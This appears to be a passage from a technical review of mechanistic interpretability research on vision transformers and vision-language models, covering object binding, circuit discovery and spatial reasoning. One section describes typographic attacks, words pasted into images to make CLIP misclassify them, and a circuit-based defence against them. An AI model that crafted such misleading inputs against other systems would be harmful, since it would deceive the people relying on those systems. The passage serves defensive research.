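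*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network with the comparison built in. It represents each object as a string of bits and compares the bits at the same position in two objects. The pattern of matches is familiar even when the objects are new, so the network can generalise from very few training objects. The transformers tested alongside it needed richer data. However, the built-in comparison is a disadvantage on tasks that combine several relations. On one of these, the network was less accurate than the transformers even on familiar shapes, and it fell further behind as the number of relations grew.

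## Tracing components in vision transformers

Several pretrained vision transformers learn to represent which patches belong to the same object, even though ordinary pretraining doesn't include labels for where objects are. This grouping is the closest counterpart in images to joining the pieces of a word in a language model. Researchers have started to identify attention heads that contribute to it, and they have extracted circuits for recognising particular classes of object. They have not yet explained any of these circuits step by step, as they have for a few tasks in language models.

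### Grouping patches into objects

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* describes a probe that receives the vectors of two patches, $x$ and $y$, from the same layer. It estimates the probability that the patches belong to the same object:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

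To see why the probe multiplies the vectors, suppose one number in each vector is +1 for patches of one dog and −1 for patches of another. The product of two patches' numbers is +1 if they show the same dog and −1 if they show different dogs. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the two cases. The researchers also tried a probe based on a sum. It did much worse, which they took as a sign that the model represents the relation in a quadratic form. This is weak evidence about the model, because a sum fails even in this example, where each patch's vector simply identifies its dog.

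The probes were trained on ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects. The two patches in a pair usually belong to different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives each model's best layer, with depth running from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top.

| Model | Depth of the best layer | Accuracy at that layer (%) |
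|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 1.00 | 86.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.82 | 87.5 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.78 | 90.2 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.77 | 88.8 |
| Supervised, large | 0.39 | 84.2 |
| CLIP, large | 0.65 | 82.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 0.13 | 76.3 |

The large DINOv2 made nearly two-thirds fewer errors than always giving the same answer would, and the masked autoencoder about one-seventh fewer. A rule with a single distance threshold reached 77.2%, slightly more than the masked autoencoder. In DINOv2 the signal emerged in the middle layers and peaked later, whereas in CLIP and the supervised model it was about equally readable in all layers. The researchers conclude that binding depends on the pretraining objective.

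However, the comparison may favour DINOv2, which processed each photograph whole, at 518 pixels square. CLIP received each photograph as several separate crops of 224 pixels, so patches in different crops could not exchange information.

The signal is more specific than an object's class. A probe that first assigned each patch to a class such as "car" and then compared the classes did worse than the pairwise probe. As a harder test, the researchers made an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the pairwise probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it grouped the patches of each object, and in the late layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together.

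A vision transformer can distinguish two identical objects only by their position. Two patches with the same content and the same position vector would enter the first layer as the same vector, and every layer would process them identically. In the large DINOv2, probes for a patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. The researchers suggest that the model uses position to keep objects separate and then discards it. This would explain why the cars merge, although the evidence for that merging comes from a few constructed images.

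### Removing the binding signal

To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, the researchers took the part of each vector that the probe relies on at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. In a second experiment, they instead used the true outlines to give all of an object's patches the average of their binding vectors. They then trained new output layers for two tasks, labelling each region with a class and separating individual objects. The scores measure overlap with the true regions. The last column gives the loss that DINO's training minimises.

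| Change at layer 18 | Labelling classes (%) | Separating objects (%) | DINO loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half of the patches shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All patches shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| Fully replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

Shuffling lowered the score for separating objects by about 20% and the score for labelling classes by about 11%. The larger loss is expected, but the smaller one suggests that the shuffled part also carries information about class. The improvement in the last two rows is less informative, because the true outlines supply part of the answer. A useful control would be to shuffle an equally large random part of the vectors, as Elazar and colleagues did for BERT. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between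 binding and performance on these tasks.

Their abstract also states that the signal "actively guides attention". The evidence is a correlation between the probe's scores at one layer and the attention weights at the next, which was 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers. These correlations account for 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. Binding may be one influence on where heads attend, but they did not test whether changing the signal changes attention.

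### Heads that respond to continuous outlines

A probe can detect that two patches belong together without revealing how the model computes this. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) studied one possible cue, the continuity of an outline. Gestalt psychologists proposed in the early 20th century that people tend to see elements along a smooth curve as parts of one thing.

Tartaglini and Lepori drew images of two identical blobs only 5 to 12 pixels apart, so that neither colour nor shape could distinguish them and closeness was of limited help. They trained the pairwise probe on these images for seven 12-layer ViTs. They then tested it on intact blobs and on two scrambled versions, one with each blob patch rotated in place and one with the blob patches shuffled among their original positions.

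Across the seven models, the best accuracy was 90% to 99% on intact blobs and 81% to 87% on scrambled ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Continuity therefore helps, but most of the probe's success comes from other cues. Part of the gap may also arise because the scrambled images differed from the probe's training data, which the paper describes as intact blobs only.

The masked autoencoder had the highest accuracy, 99.0%, although it had barely beaten the constant answer on photographs. The two experiments used models of different sizes and very different images. Blobs of one plain colour can be grouped by outline and position, while the parts of a photographed object often differ in colour and texture. An autoencoder has to fill in missing patches, and continuing an outline probably helps with that, so it may learn this kind of grouping without learning that a wheel and a door belong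 to the same car.

Tartaglini and Lepori next searched for the heads responsible. In images with a single blob, they moved one patch of the outline in and out of alignment with its neighbours and measured how much attention the neighbours paid to it. As a control, they rotated the moving patch, which kept its pixels but broke the curve. A head's sensitivity is

$$S = \max\left(1,\ \frac{\text{attention to the patch}}{\text{attention to the rotated patch}}\right)$$

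If the neighbours give the patch 0.24 of their attention when it completes the curve and 0.03 when it is rotated, the head scores 8. A head with values of 0.008 and 0.001 would also score 8, so a high score doesn't mean the head moves much information.

In every model, some heads scored highly when the patch was aligned, and their scores fell as it moved away. Most of these heads were in the first four layers. The scores correlated fairly well (0.66 on average) across blobs, open curves and photographed objects. In untrained models, scores were 1 in every layer except the first, so the pattern in later layers results from training.

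To test whether these heads contribute to binding, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads before each probed layer with their averages. In at least one layer of each model, this reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. They repeated the test with 20 random sets of heads, matched for the number replaced in each layer. Replacing the continuity heads typically had a more selective effect than replacing the random sets in at least one layer per model.

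Success in one layer per model is an easy standard to meet. Tartaglini and Lepori plotted the middle half of the random results as a baseline, and a random set will land above that range a quarter of the time. With about a dozen layers per model, some successes would occur by luck. But many models have more than five continuity heads, so some random sets probably included a few, which would hide part of the real effect. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". The test also measures only what the probe can decode, so it doesn't show whether the ViT uses that information.

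### From local patches to whole shapes

The same parts can form different objects when arranged differently, so recognising an object can require more than grouping its patches. The Configural Shape Score measures this ability using pairs of images that contain the same local textures but arrange them into different objects, both of which the model has to recognise. DINOv2 scored among the best of 86 vision models. In high-scoring networks, limiting the range of attention abolished the ability, and comparisons between layers showed a change from local to global coding around mid-depth.

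To examine how the intermediate layers of models such as DINOv2 do this, *Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025) separates each patch's vector into a content part and a position part. In models that are good at whole shapes, the content stays tied to its place in the image through many layers while the position information becomes more refined. Over the same layers, the attention heads gradually shift from nearby patches to distant ones, which the paper calls a "local-global handoff". Models that are poor at whole shapes lose the location of their content early and don't refine position in this way.

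This comparison between models is correlational, and the shift in attention resembles the general shift that Raghu and colleagues found in ViTs trained for ordinary classification. The result for register tokens is closer to an intervention. Without registers, some ViTs use uninformative patches to store global information, and those patches lose information about their own part of the image. Registers store the global information instead, and the paper reports that adding them directly improves whole-shape processing.

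The refinement of position seems to conflict with the binding experiments, in which DINOv2 loses position information near the top. These findings can both be true if the model makes position more precise while relating patches to one another, then discards it in the last few layers.

### How far the comparison with words goes

Tartaglini and Lepori describe their work as a search for the visual counterpart of detokenization. The comparison is reasonable for attention, because in both kinds of model, heads in early layers connect neighbouring tokens that fit together, such as the word pieces "fo" and "lder" or two image patches that share an outline. The evidence for word pieces is much stronger, since Busigin and Pinter moved a large part of the joining from one word to another by copying the output of a single layer.

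They also found that an MLP combines the pieces once attention has brought them together. No equivalent step is known for patches. A joined word ends up at its last token, where later layers can use it. The binding signal is instead spread over all the patches of an object and appears only when the probe compares two of them. Language models did most of their joining within the first 30% of their layers, but the binding signal in three of the four DINOv2 models peaked about four-fifths of the way through the layers.

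Another difference is that many words also exist as single tokens, which gives researchers a correct result to compare against, while objects have no such reference. A wheel is both an object and part of a car, so the probe's accuracy depends partly on how people chose to outline objects.

### Finding a class circuit with Vi-CD

Binding experiments start from a function and look for the components that perform it. Circuit discovery starts from the model's answer and looks for the connections that produce it. Żukowska and colleagues adapted a method for finding circuits in language models to ViTs and named it Vi-CD. For a class such as "zebra", it works as follows:

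1. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the input, every attention head and MLP, and the class scores. A connection links each component to every later one that receives its output through the residual stream. To save time, all the heads in a layer share one input node. By the kinds of connection that Żukowska and colleagues list, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 connections instead of more than 11,000.
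2. **Prepare pairs of images.** They use 128 photographs of the class that the model classifies correctly. In a second version of each one, an inpainting model has filled the place of the object with plausible background.
3. **Prune.** They replace what one connection carries with its value from the inpainted image. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, the connection stays replaced. They then test the next one.
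4. **Test the remaining circuit.** They measure how often the model still recognises the zebras when only the remaining connections carry values from the original photographs.

During steps 3 and 4, each component $v$ receives

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big]$$

where $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ contributes for the original image, $r_u(\tilde x)$ is what it contributes for the inpainted one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if not. Suppose three components contribute 5, 2 and 1 for the original and 1, 2 and 0 for the inpainted version. If only the first connection is in the circuit, $v$ receives 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 instead of 8. Leaving out the second connection makes no difference, because its value is the same in both images. Connections that carry only background drop out in this way, as Żukowska and colleagues intended.

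They compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from language research. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement without carrying it out, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200. Circuits from EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than random pruning. Results were similar in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Vi-CD takes more computing time than the other two methods because it has to test every connection at least once.

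The accuracy figure covers only images of the target class, so a zebra circuit that labeled every animal a zebra would also pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly checked for this problem by merging the circuits for two classes, and they report that the merged circuit could tell images of the two apart.

Similar classes also had similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which was closest to those for rifles. But the circuit for a single class varied between runs that used different images of that class. The overlap, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections share 150. Connections from attention heads were the least stable.

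Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. If two routes carry the same information, pruning can remove either one, and the other then becomes essential. They suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. Larger samples of images gave more consistent circuits, so some of the variation also comes from the sample.

### Blocking text that misleads CLIP

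Text in an image is known to mislead CLIP. If someone adds the word "orange" to a photograph of something else, the model may classify it as an orange. Żukowska and colleagues looked for the circuit behind such errors in OpenCLIP, using the image with text as the original and the same image without text as the corrupted version.

For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its outputs for the two images. This gave a direction $v$ associated with the text. When the model processed new images, they subtracted that direction from the component's output $h$ wherever it was present:

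$$h' = h - \alpha\, \max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The table gives averages over 13 attack words, as percentages before and after the correction.

| Placement of the text | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy on images with text | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
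| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the correction strength that cut successful attacks by about 90%, so the accuracies in the last two columns are more informative. For text on the image itself, the correction restored most of the lost accuracy and only slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, but for text around the border it lowered the latter by seven points.

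Correcting connections in the early layers alone also blocked many attacks, which suggests that information about the text enters recognisable routes early. Correcting random connections had a weaker and less consistent effect. Correcting connections outside the circuit made the attacks less successful only when the model's general performance was already collapsing, and sometimes made them more successful.

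A second test had a less specific effect. Żukowska and colleagues used weapon-related circuits to stop a model from matching harmless images with captions that contained words for dangerous things. The error score fell from 11.7% to about 5%, but using random connections instead also lowered it, to about 9%. About 40% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having found the right circuit.

These interventions are good evidence that the typographic circuits carry the misleading information, but they don't show what each component does with it. Żukowska and colleagues list the heads and MLPs in each circuit and how they connect. They don't identify separate roles for the heads, such as finding letters or passing the word on, whereas Wang and colleagues did identify such separate roles for the heads that handle repeated names in GPT-2.

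### Named features in circuits for abstract concepts

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced circuits whose parts do have names. They asked how a ViT recognises an abstract idea such as anger, which has no appearance of its own. They hypothesised that it does so through concrete things associated with the idea, so that fire and a frowning face lead to "angry".

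They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and analysed 3,000 of the icons in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Like Lindsey and colleagues in their work on Claude, they replaced the MLPs with transcoders, which reproduce an MLP's output from a list of learned features. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the score for the concept. They assigned the score a credit of 1 and worked backwards, dividing the credit at each step among the contributing features in proportion to their contributions. For example, two features that contributed 3 and 1 to the score would receive credits of 0.75 and 0.25. Circuits in CLIP contained 162 features on average.

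Features in the early and middle layers received most of the credit. Features for colours, shapes and other perceptual properties had the largest share at every depth, while the shares of objects, text and abstract ideas rose with depth. Ding and colleagues stress that this change was gradual, which is evidence against sharply separated stages, at least for these images.

Some individual routes stayed perceptual throughout, and others depended mainly on objects. For icons with visible writing, CLIP often used a separate route, from perceptual features to textual ones. In one example, features for black strokes led to features for a bright cartoon style, then to a font feature and finally to "bang". This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions, so it probably reflects CLIP's training on text.

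The feature names may be misleading. A language model listed what each icon shows, and Ding and colleagues labelled features by how well their activity matched those lists. For each icon, they allowed only labels for things present in it, so a circuit for an icon with fire and a face will tend to have sensible names whatever its features respond to in other icons. The transcoders also had 1,024 active features per token, although the vectors they reproduce have only 768 numbers. Since 768 suitable features can reproduce any such vector exactly, training did little to push the transcoders towards a few meaningful ones.

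In a causal test, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features with the most credit. At one noise level, disturbing the features that accounted for half of the credit made the correct concept about seven times less likely. Disturbing the same number of random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of features are inactive for any given image, and the random features were not matched for activity, so most of them were probably inactive.

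The circuits failed a stricter test in which Ding and colleagues kept only a circuit's features and disrupted the rest. The score for the concept was then about as low as with a random circuit. It recovered to half of its normal value when they restored the most active 3% of the outside features, and to 98% when they restored 4%. With a random circuit, restoring the same 4% recovered less than a quarter. The circuit therefore seems necessary for the normal score but far from sufficient.

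Ding and colleagues call the extra features a small complement, but the transcoders have 589,824 features in all. If the percentages refer to all the features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600, which is many times the size of the circuit and most of the features active for an image.

Vi-CD's circuits can support a correct classification almost alone, but their steps have not been named. The circuits for abstract concepts are named, but they need the rest of the model to support the answer. Kim and colleagues' feature circuits for objects such as apples are also named, but they leave part of each vector unexplained and don't identify which heads are responsible. The best causal evidence for an order of steps comes from object comparison in fine-tuned CLIP, where the components are also mostly unknown.

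### Why clean pairs of images are hard to build

Tracing components in vision transformers is difficult partly because researchers can't easily change one thing in an image without changing others. Wang and colleagues could change a name and leave the rest of the sentence intact, but removing an object from a photograph requires filling the gap with new pixels. If researchers use an inpainting model to remove a zebra, the circuit they find reflects the difference between the zebra and its replacement, including any odd texture or leftover shadow.

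The change also spreads faster in most ViTs. Every patch can attend to the altered ones from the first layer on, so even the vectors of unaltered patches may differ between runs after that layer. In a GPT-style model, the tokens before the changed word have identical vectors in both runs, which gives researchers a fixed reference.

Vilas and colleagues found that a ViT uses an object's surroundings to identify it, and the inpainted images still contain those surroundings. Connections outside a Vi-CD circuit can therefore still carry information about the background, such as grass or railway tracks, during the test. The circuit's accuracy shows that the information it adds about the object is enough when combined with what the background already provides.

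Removing a whole object also changes too much to reveal individual steps. A zebra and an empty field differ in outline, legs, stripes and the presence of any animal, so the resulting circuit includes the processing of all these differences. The name-swapping sentences isolated one question, which helped Wang and colleagues identify what each group of heads did.

Pairs of images can be more precise when the change between them is small. Adding text to a photograph leaves most of it intact, and rotating one patch breaks an outline but keeps the same pixels. Lepori and colleagues made objects interchangeable by fitting them to the patch grid, but the resulting images are very artificial. For photographs, Żukowska and colleagues suggest using image-editing methods that replace a single attribute. For example, researchers could use pairs of zebra images that differ only in the stripes to look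 for components that detect stripes, then test whether the components that recognise zebras depend on them.

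## Steps that run from an image encoder into a language model

Many vision transformers now serve as the image encoder in a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. This helps researchers who want pairs of inputs that differ in only one detail, because they can change either the image or a word in the question. But these models have two stacks of layers, one in the vision transformer and one in the language model, and a sequence of steps could occur in either stack or run across both. The interpretation of an experiment therefore depends on which stack the researchers measured or changed.

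### From patches to words

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Seeing Before Answering*. A ViT such as CLIP processes the image, and the system takes the patch vectors from one late layer, commonly the second-to-last. A small network called a projector converts each patch vector into a vector of the length the language model uses. In the models they studied, the projector has the same form as the MLP in a transformer layer. The language model receives the converted vectors as image tokens alongside the vectors for the words of the question, and each image token has its own residual stream, just as a word does. Developers typically freeze the ViT while they train the projector on images with text, so the ViT's layers still do what they learned in pretraining.

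The language model therefore usually receives the vectors from a single depth of the ViT. Liu and colleagues tried other depths in two models, on seven tests each. Another layer was more accurate than the default in 13 of the 14 cases, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points.

### Finding an object's position, then its colour

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes a description of an image. If the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a", the model should continue with "blue". To do this, it could locate the remaining object and then use its position to look up its colour.

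To look for these two steps, the researchers ran the model on a second image with the same caption. They then copied one attention head's output at the caption's last token from this run into the original run. The table shows the output expected from the model, depending on what the head passes on.

| Second image | If the head passes on a position | If the head passes on a colour |
|---|---|---|
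| The square and the circle have swapped places | red | blue (no change) |
| A green triangle has replaced the circle | blue (no change) | green |

A head's score is how much the copying raises the logit of the new answer relative to that of the original one. If the logit of "red" was 4 below that of "blue" before the copying and is 1 above it afterward, the head scores 5. Assouel and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 examples of each kind. The heads that pass on a position were mostly in layers 18 to 21 of the language model, and those that pass on a colour were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

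The switch to "red" is good evidence that one step depends on the other. The correct answer was "blue" in both runs, so the copied value can't have been the other run's answer. The simplest explanation is that later components used the copied position to look up a colour in the original image.

The position heads attend mainly to the words for the object the caption has just described, presumably so that the model doesn't describe it again, while the retrieval heads attend to the image tokens of the object that comes next. Assouel and colleagues found a third group in layers 15 to 17, which acts earlier, at the words of the caption. These heads attend to the object the words describe and seem to attach its position to those words.

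Another experiment changed the image tokens' keys, the vectors that help determine where attention heads attend. The researchers averaged, over many images, the difference between the keys at two positions, which should leave information about position but not about any particular colour or shape. They then added this average difference to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. From layer 21 onwards, this intervention was 93% to 99% effective at making the model name the other object's colour. It was far less effective in earlier layers.

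Assouel and colleagues also used these steps to explain mistakes. On a grid of 16 objects, the model identified the missing object 79% of the time when the objects drew on nine colours and nine shapes, but only 59% when they drew on four of each and so shared more features. Its position signal was also weaker on the less varied images. For these images, the researchers replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average from the more varied images where the target was in the same place, and accuracy rose to 70%. This shows that later layers use the position. The result is weaker evidence that the weak position signal caused the mistakes, because the researchers chose the replacement using the correct position, which gave the model part of the answer.

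### Where the position comes from

All of these heads are in the language model, and the study doesn't establish whether the ViT or the language model works out the positions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with five models, including Qwen2-VL-7B. In its simplest task, an image contains three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on one side of the middle one.

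They first copied the last token's whole vector from a run with different colours and a different direction in the question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this did not change the answer up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour that the original image had at the other run's target position. From layer 23 on, it named the other run's colour. All five models went through this sequence from position to colour, though at different layers.

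Cui and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the projector's output vectors for the squares' tokens to tell left, middle and right apart. The probe was almost perfect on new images. They also applied it to background tokens, which it had not been trained on. It labelled whole vertical strips the same way, so empty tokens above and below the left square were also classified as "left".

To test whether the model uses this position information, the researchers exchanged it between two squares without moving their colours. Suppose the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second image shows them in reverse. The researchers replaced the red square's vectors with those of the red square in the second image, and did the same for blue. The red square's vectors then came from the right side of an image, and the blue square's from the left. If the model relies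 on the position information in these vectors, it should identify the square to the left of the green one as blue.

Swapping the whole strips reliably changed the answer, both at the projector's output and in the language model's layers up to about layer 24. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not, so the background evidently carries position information that the model uses.

The test doesn't show how evenly the information is spread. In Qwen2-VL-7B, an image is a 12-by-12 grid of tokens, a square covers four of them, and a strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, swapping two of them replaces 96 of the 144 tokens, while swapping two squares replaces eight.

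The result also makes it more plausible that the ViTs Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned kept some object information in background patches, where their swaps could not affect it.

### Coordinates and order inside the encoder

Cui and colleagues also trained probes on the layers of the ViTs. In Gemma-3-4B, the strips were present before the first attention layer because its encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch. Qwen2-VL's encoder instead builds position into the attention calculation, and its strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

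A strip could therefore reflect only a patch's coordinates. To test whether the encoders also represent order, the researchers used two layouts of squares, one shifted left and the other right. The rightmost square of the left layout was in the same place as the leftmost square of the right layout. Coordinates alone can't distinguish these two squares, so a probe that used only coordinates could classify at most about five in six squares correctly, or 83%. In Gemma, the accuracy of a probe trained on both layouts rose from 81% at layer 0 to 99% at layer 10. In Qwen2-VL, it rose from 23% to nearly 100%. Both encoders therefore come to represent each square's order relative to the others, which is a relation between objects. A probe trained on one layout mostly failed on the other, so the vectors also contain a lot of information about absolute position.

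### What the language model can do without the encoder's help

To see whether the language model can work out the order by itself, Cui and colleagues removed this information from its input. They replaced each object's vectors with those of the same object shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background vectors with those of an empty image. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the change. Guessing would give 33%.

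| Model | Coloured squares | Coloured shapes | Pictures of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

Most scores stayed above chance, so the language models could partly recover the order, presumably because the image tokens still arrived in their usual places in the sequence. Under these conditions, exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. The language model had apparently built its own record of the order and stored it in the objects' tokens.

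In Pixtral, unlike in the other models, exchanging strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, even with the input intact. Exchanging squares after the removal worked in the same layers. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model constructs the order with little help from the encoder, which may be why Pixtral does poorly on these tasks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging strips had no effect at the projector's output but worked from layer 1 of the language model onwards. This model also feeds vectors from intermediate ViT layers into the first layers of the language model, so the projector isn't the only route into the language model.

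The researchers then tried to correct errors on ordinary photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. This fixed 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions, but they had picked the best strength for each photograph separately. When they chose the strength on one set of errors and tested it on another, the method fixed 32% to 38%, compared with 16% to 19% for random directions. It is also unclear why the method works, because according to the paper's formula every token receives the same addition, which can't by itself indicate which object is on the left.

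### Matching objects and matching relations

The position experiments concern how a model picks out one object, while Minegishi and colleagues studied a task closer to judging whether two pairs show the same relation. The model receives two example images with a made-up label and has to decide which of two further images should get the same label. The examples might show blue circles and red triangles, both in the order small, large, small. One candidate, the relational match, repeats the size pattern with green squares, while the other reuses the circles and triangles without the pattern. The researchers recorded how often each model chose the relational match.

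Larger models generally chose it more often. In the Gemma-4 family, the rate rose from 26% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest. In Qwen3.5, the rate was 50% with 0.8 billion parameters and 89% with 9 billion.

To follow the choice through the language model, Minegishi and colleagues compared the vectors at the last token of each of the four images at every layer. They scored how well the similarities fitted an object template, in which the candidate with familiar objects resembles both examples, and a relational template, in which the candidate with the same pattern does. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the object score was higher in the early layers, and the relational score overtook it at about 30% of the depth. The relational score overtook the object score at about 45% of the depth in the 4-billion-parameter model and never did in the smallest model.

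This may be less of a handover than the method makes it look. The templates have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, so when one score rises, the other tends to fall. The language model's first layers also start from the encoder's output, where images of the same objects probably already have similar representations. The early "object" phase may therefore come from the encoder rather than from a step the language model performs.

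The researchers also patched individual heads at the last token of the prompt in Gemma-4-26B, whose language model has 30 layers. They compared runs where the relational match was image A with runs where it was image B. A head in layer 12 favoured the object match most strongly, and a head in layer 28 favoured the relational match. In five other models from three families, the strongest relational head was between 51% and 87% of the way through the network.

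The two runs in this comparison differ in which letter is the relational answer, so a head that merely passes on the chosen letter would score as highly as one that represents the relation. A head that close to the output might well just pass on the letter. The two-condition test on Qwen2-VL avoids this problem.

Minegishi and colleagues then set the strongest relational heads to zero. The table gives the percentage of relational choices over 60 judgments.

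| Heads set to zero in Gemma-4-26B | Direct answer | After reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| The three strongest | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The direct answers clearly depend on these heads, but the 50% score doesn't show whether removing them destroyed the comparison or only the ability to report it. The relational match was image A in half of the trials, so a model that always answered "A" would also score exactly 50%. Results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the model has to produce a whole grid, support a wider role for the heads. Removing these three heads lowered accuracy more than removing three random heads did.

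When the model writes out its reasoning, it can state the pattern in words and attend to those words when it answers. This may be why it no longer needs the three heads, although Minegishi and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. So the layers that matter for a direct answer may matter much less when the model reasons in writing.

The researchers describe the object and relational processes as competing to determine the answer. They did not test whether the processes form a pipeline, in which the relational heads would use the object heads' output.

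### Disabling the heads for early functions

In a pipeline, damage to an early step should spread to later ones. Jiang, Ma and colleagues tested this with 1,409 visual questions, divided into 5,744 simpler ones, in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025). Each simpler question required one of eight functions, such as recognising a colour, recalling a fact or doing arithmetic. They trained a probe on every attention head to predict which function the model was using, and assigned each function the heads that predicted it best. They then masked heads by shrinking their output almost to nothing.

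The table shows what happened to three later functions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The first five rows count only questions that the intact model answered correctly, so the baseline is 100%. The last row comes from a separate experiment on the same model.

| Masked heads | Maths (%) | Decision-making (%) | Inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | 27 | 73 | 59 |
| High-level vision | 34 | 64 | 54 |
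| Recalling visual knowledge | 50 | 55 | 54 |
| Recalling verbal knowledge | 17 | 56 | 65 |
| Extracting information from text | 22 | 58 | 52 |
| A random 10% of all heads | 66 | 63 | 85 |

Jiang and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence of a hierarchy in which early functions support later ones. The results for maths and inference fit this if the last row is a fair comparison, but the results for decision-making don't, because masking random heads did about as much damage. The main experiment had no random-head control of its own.

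The damage can also spread in a simpler way, through the prompt, because the researchers included the model's answers to earlier questions when asking later ones. If masking the vision heads makes the model misread a number in the first question, the wrong number appears in the prompt for the next. The experiment therefore shows at most that later written steps depend on earlier ones, which is little evidence about the order of the layers. The heads for inference were more common in the higher layers, but those for maths were scattered throughout the network.

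### Why the language model's order isn't the encoder's

Only the matching task shows an order like the perceptual and relational stages of the fine-tuned ViTs, with objects dominant early and relations late. Even there, evidence of a causal link between the two is missing. In the position experiments, the order is partly reversed. When the question is about the square to the left of the green one, the last token carries the result of that spatial relation at layers 20 to 22, and the square's colour only afterwards. This makes sense because the model can't retrieve the colour until it has determined which square the question is about. The order of steps in a language model thus seems to depend on the question, and doesn't always run from objects to relations.

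Even if the language model clearly processed objects before relations, that would not be evidence that the ViT does the same. In most of these systems, the ViT finishes before the language model's first layer begins, and it could produce the same final vectors through many different sequences of steps. All five models that Cui and colleagues compared determined position first and colour second at the last token. Yet position information entered Gemma's encoder with the patches, emerged over several layers in Qwen2-VL's encoder, and contributed little in Pixtral, where the language model seemed to build the order itself.

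Evidence about the ViT has to come from its own layers. The layer-by-layer probes on Gemma and Qwen2-VL suggest that encoders already represent certain relations between objects within their first ten layers. But Cui and colleagues intervened only on the encoder's output and on the language model, so their experiments don't show whether the ViT's later layers use those relations.
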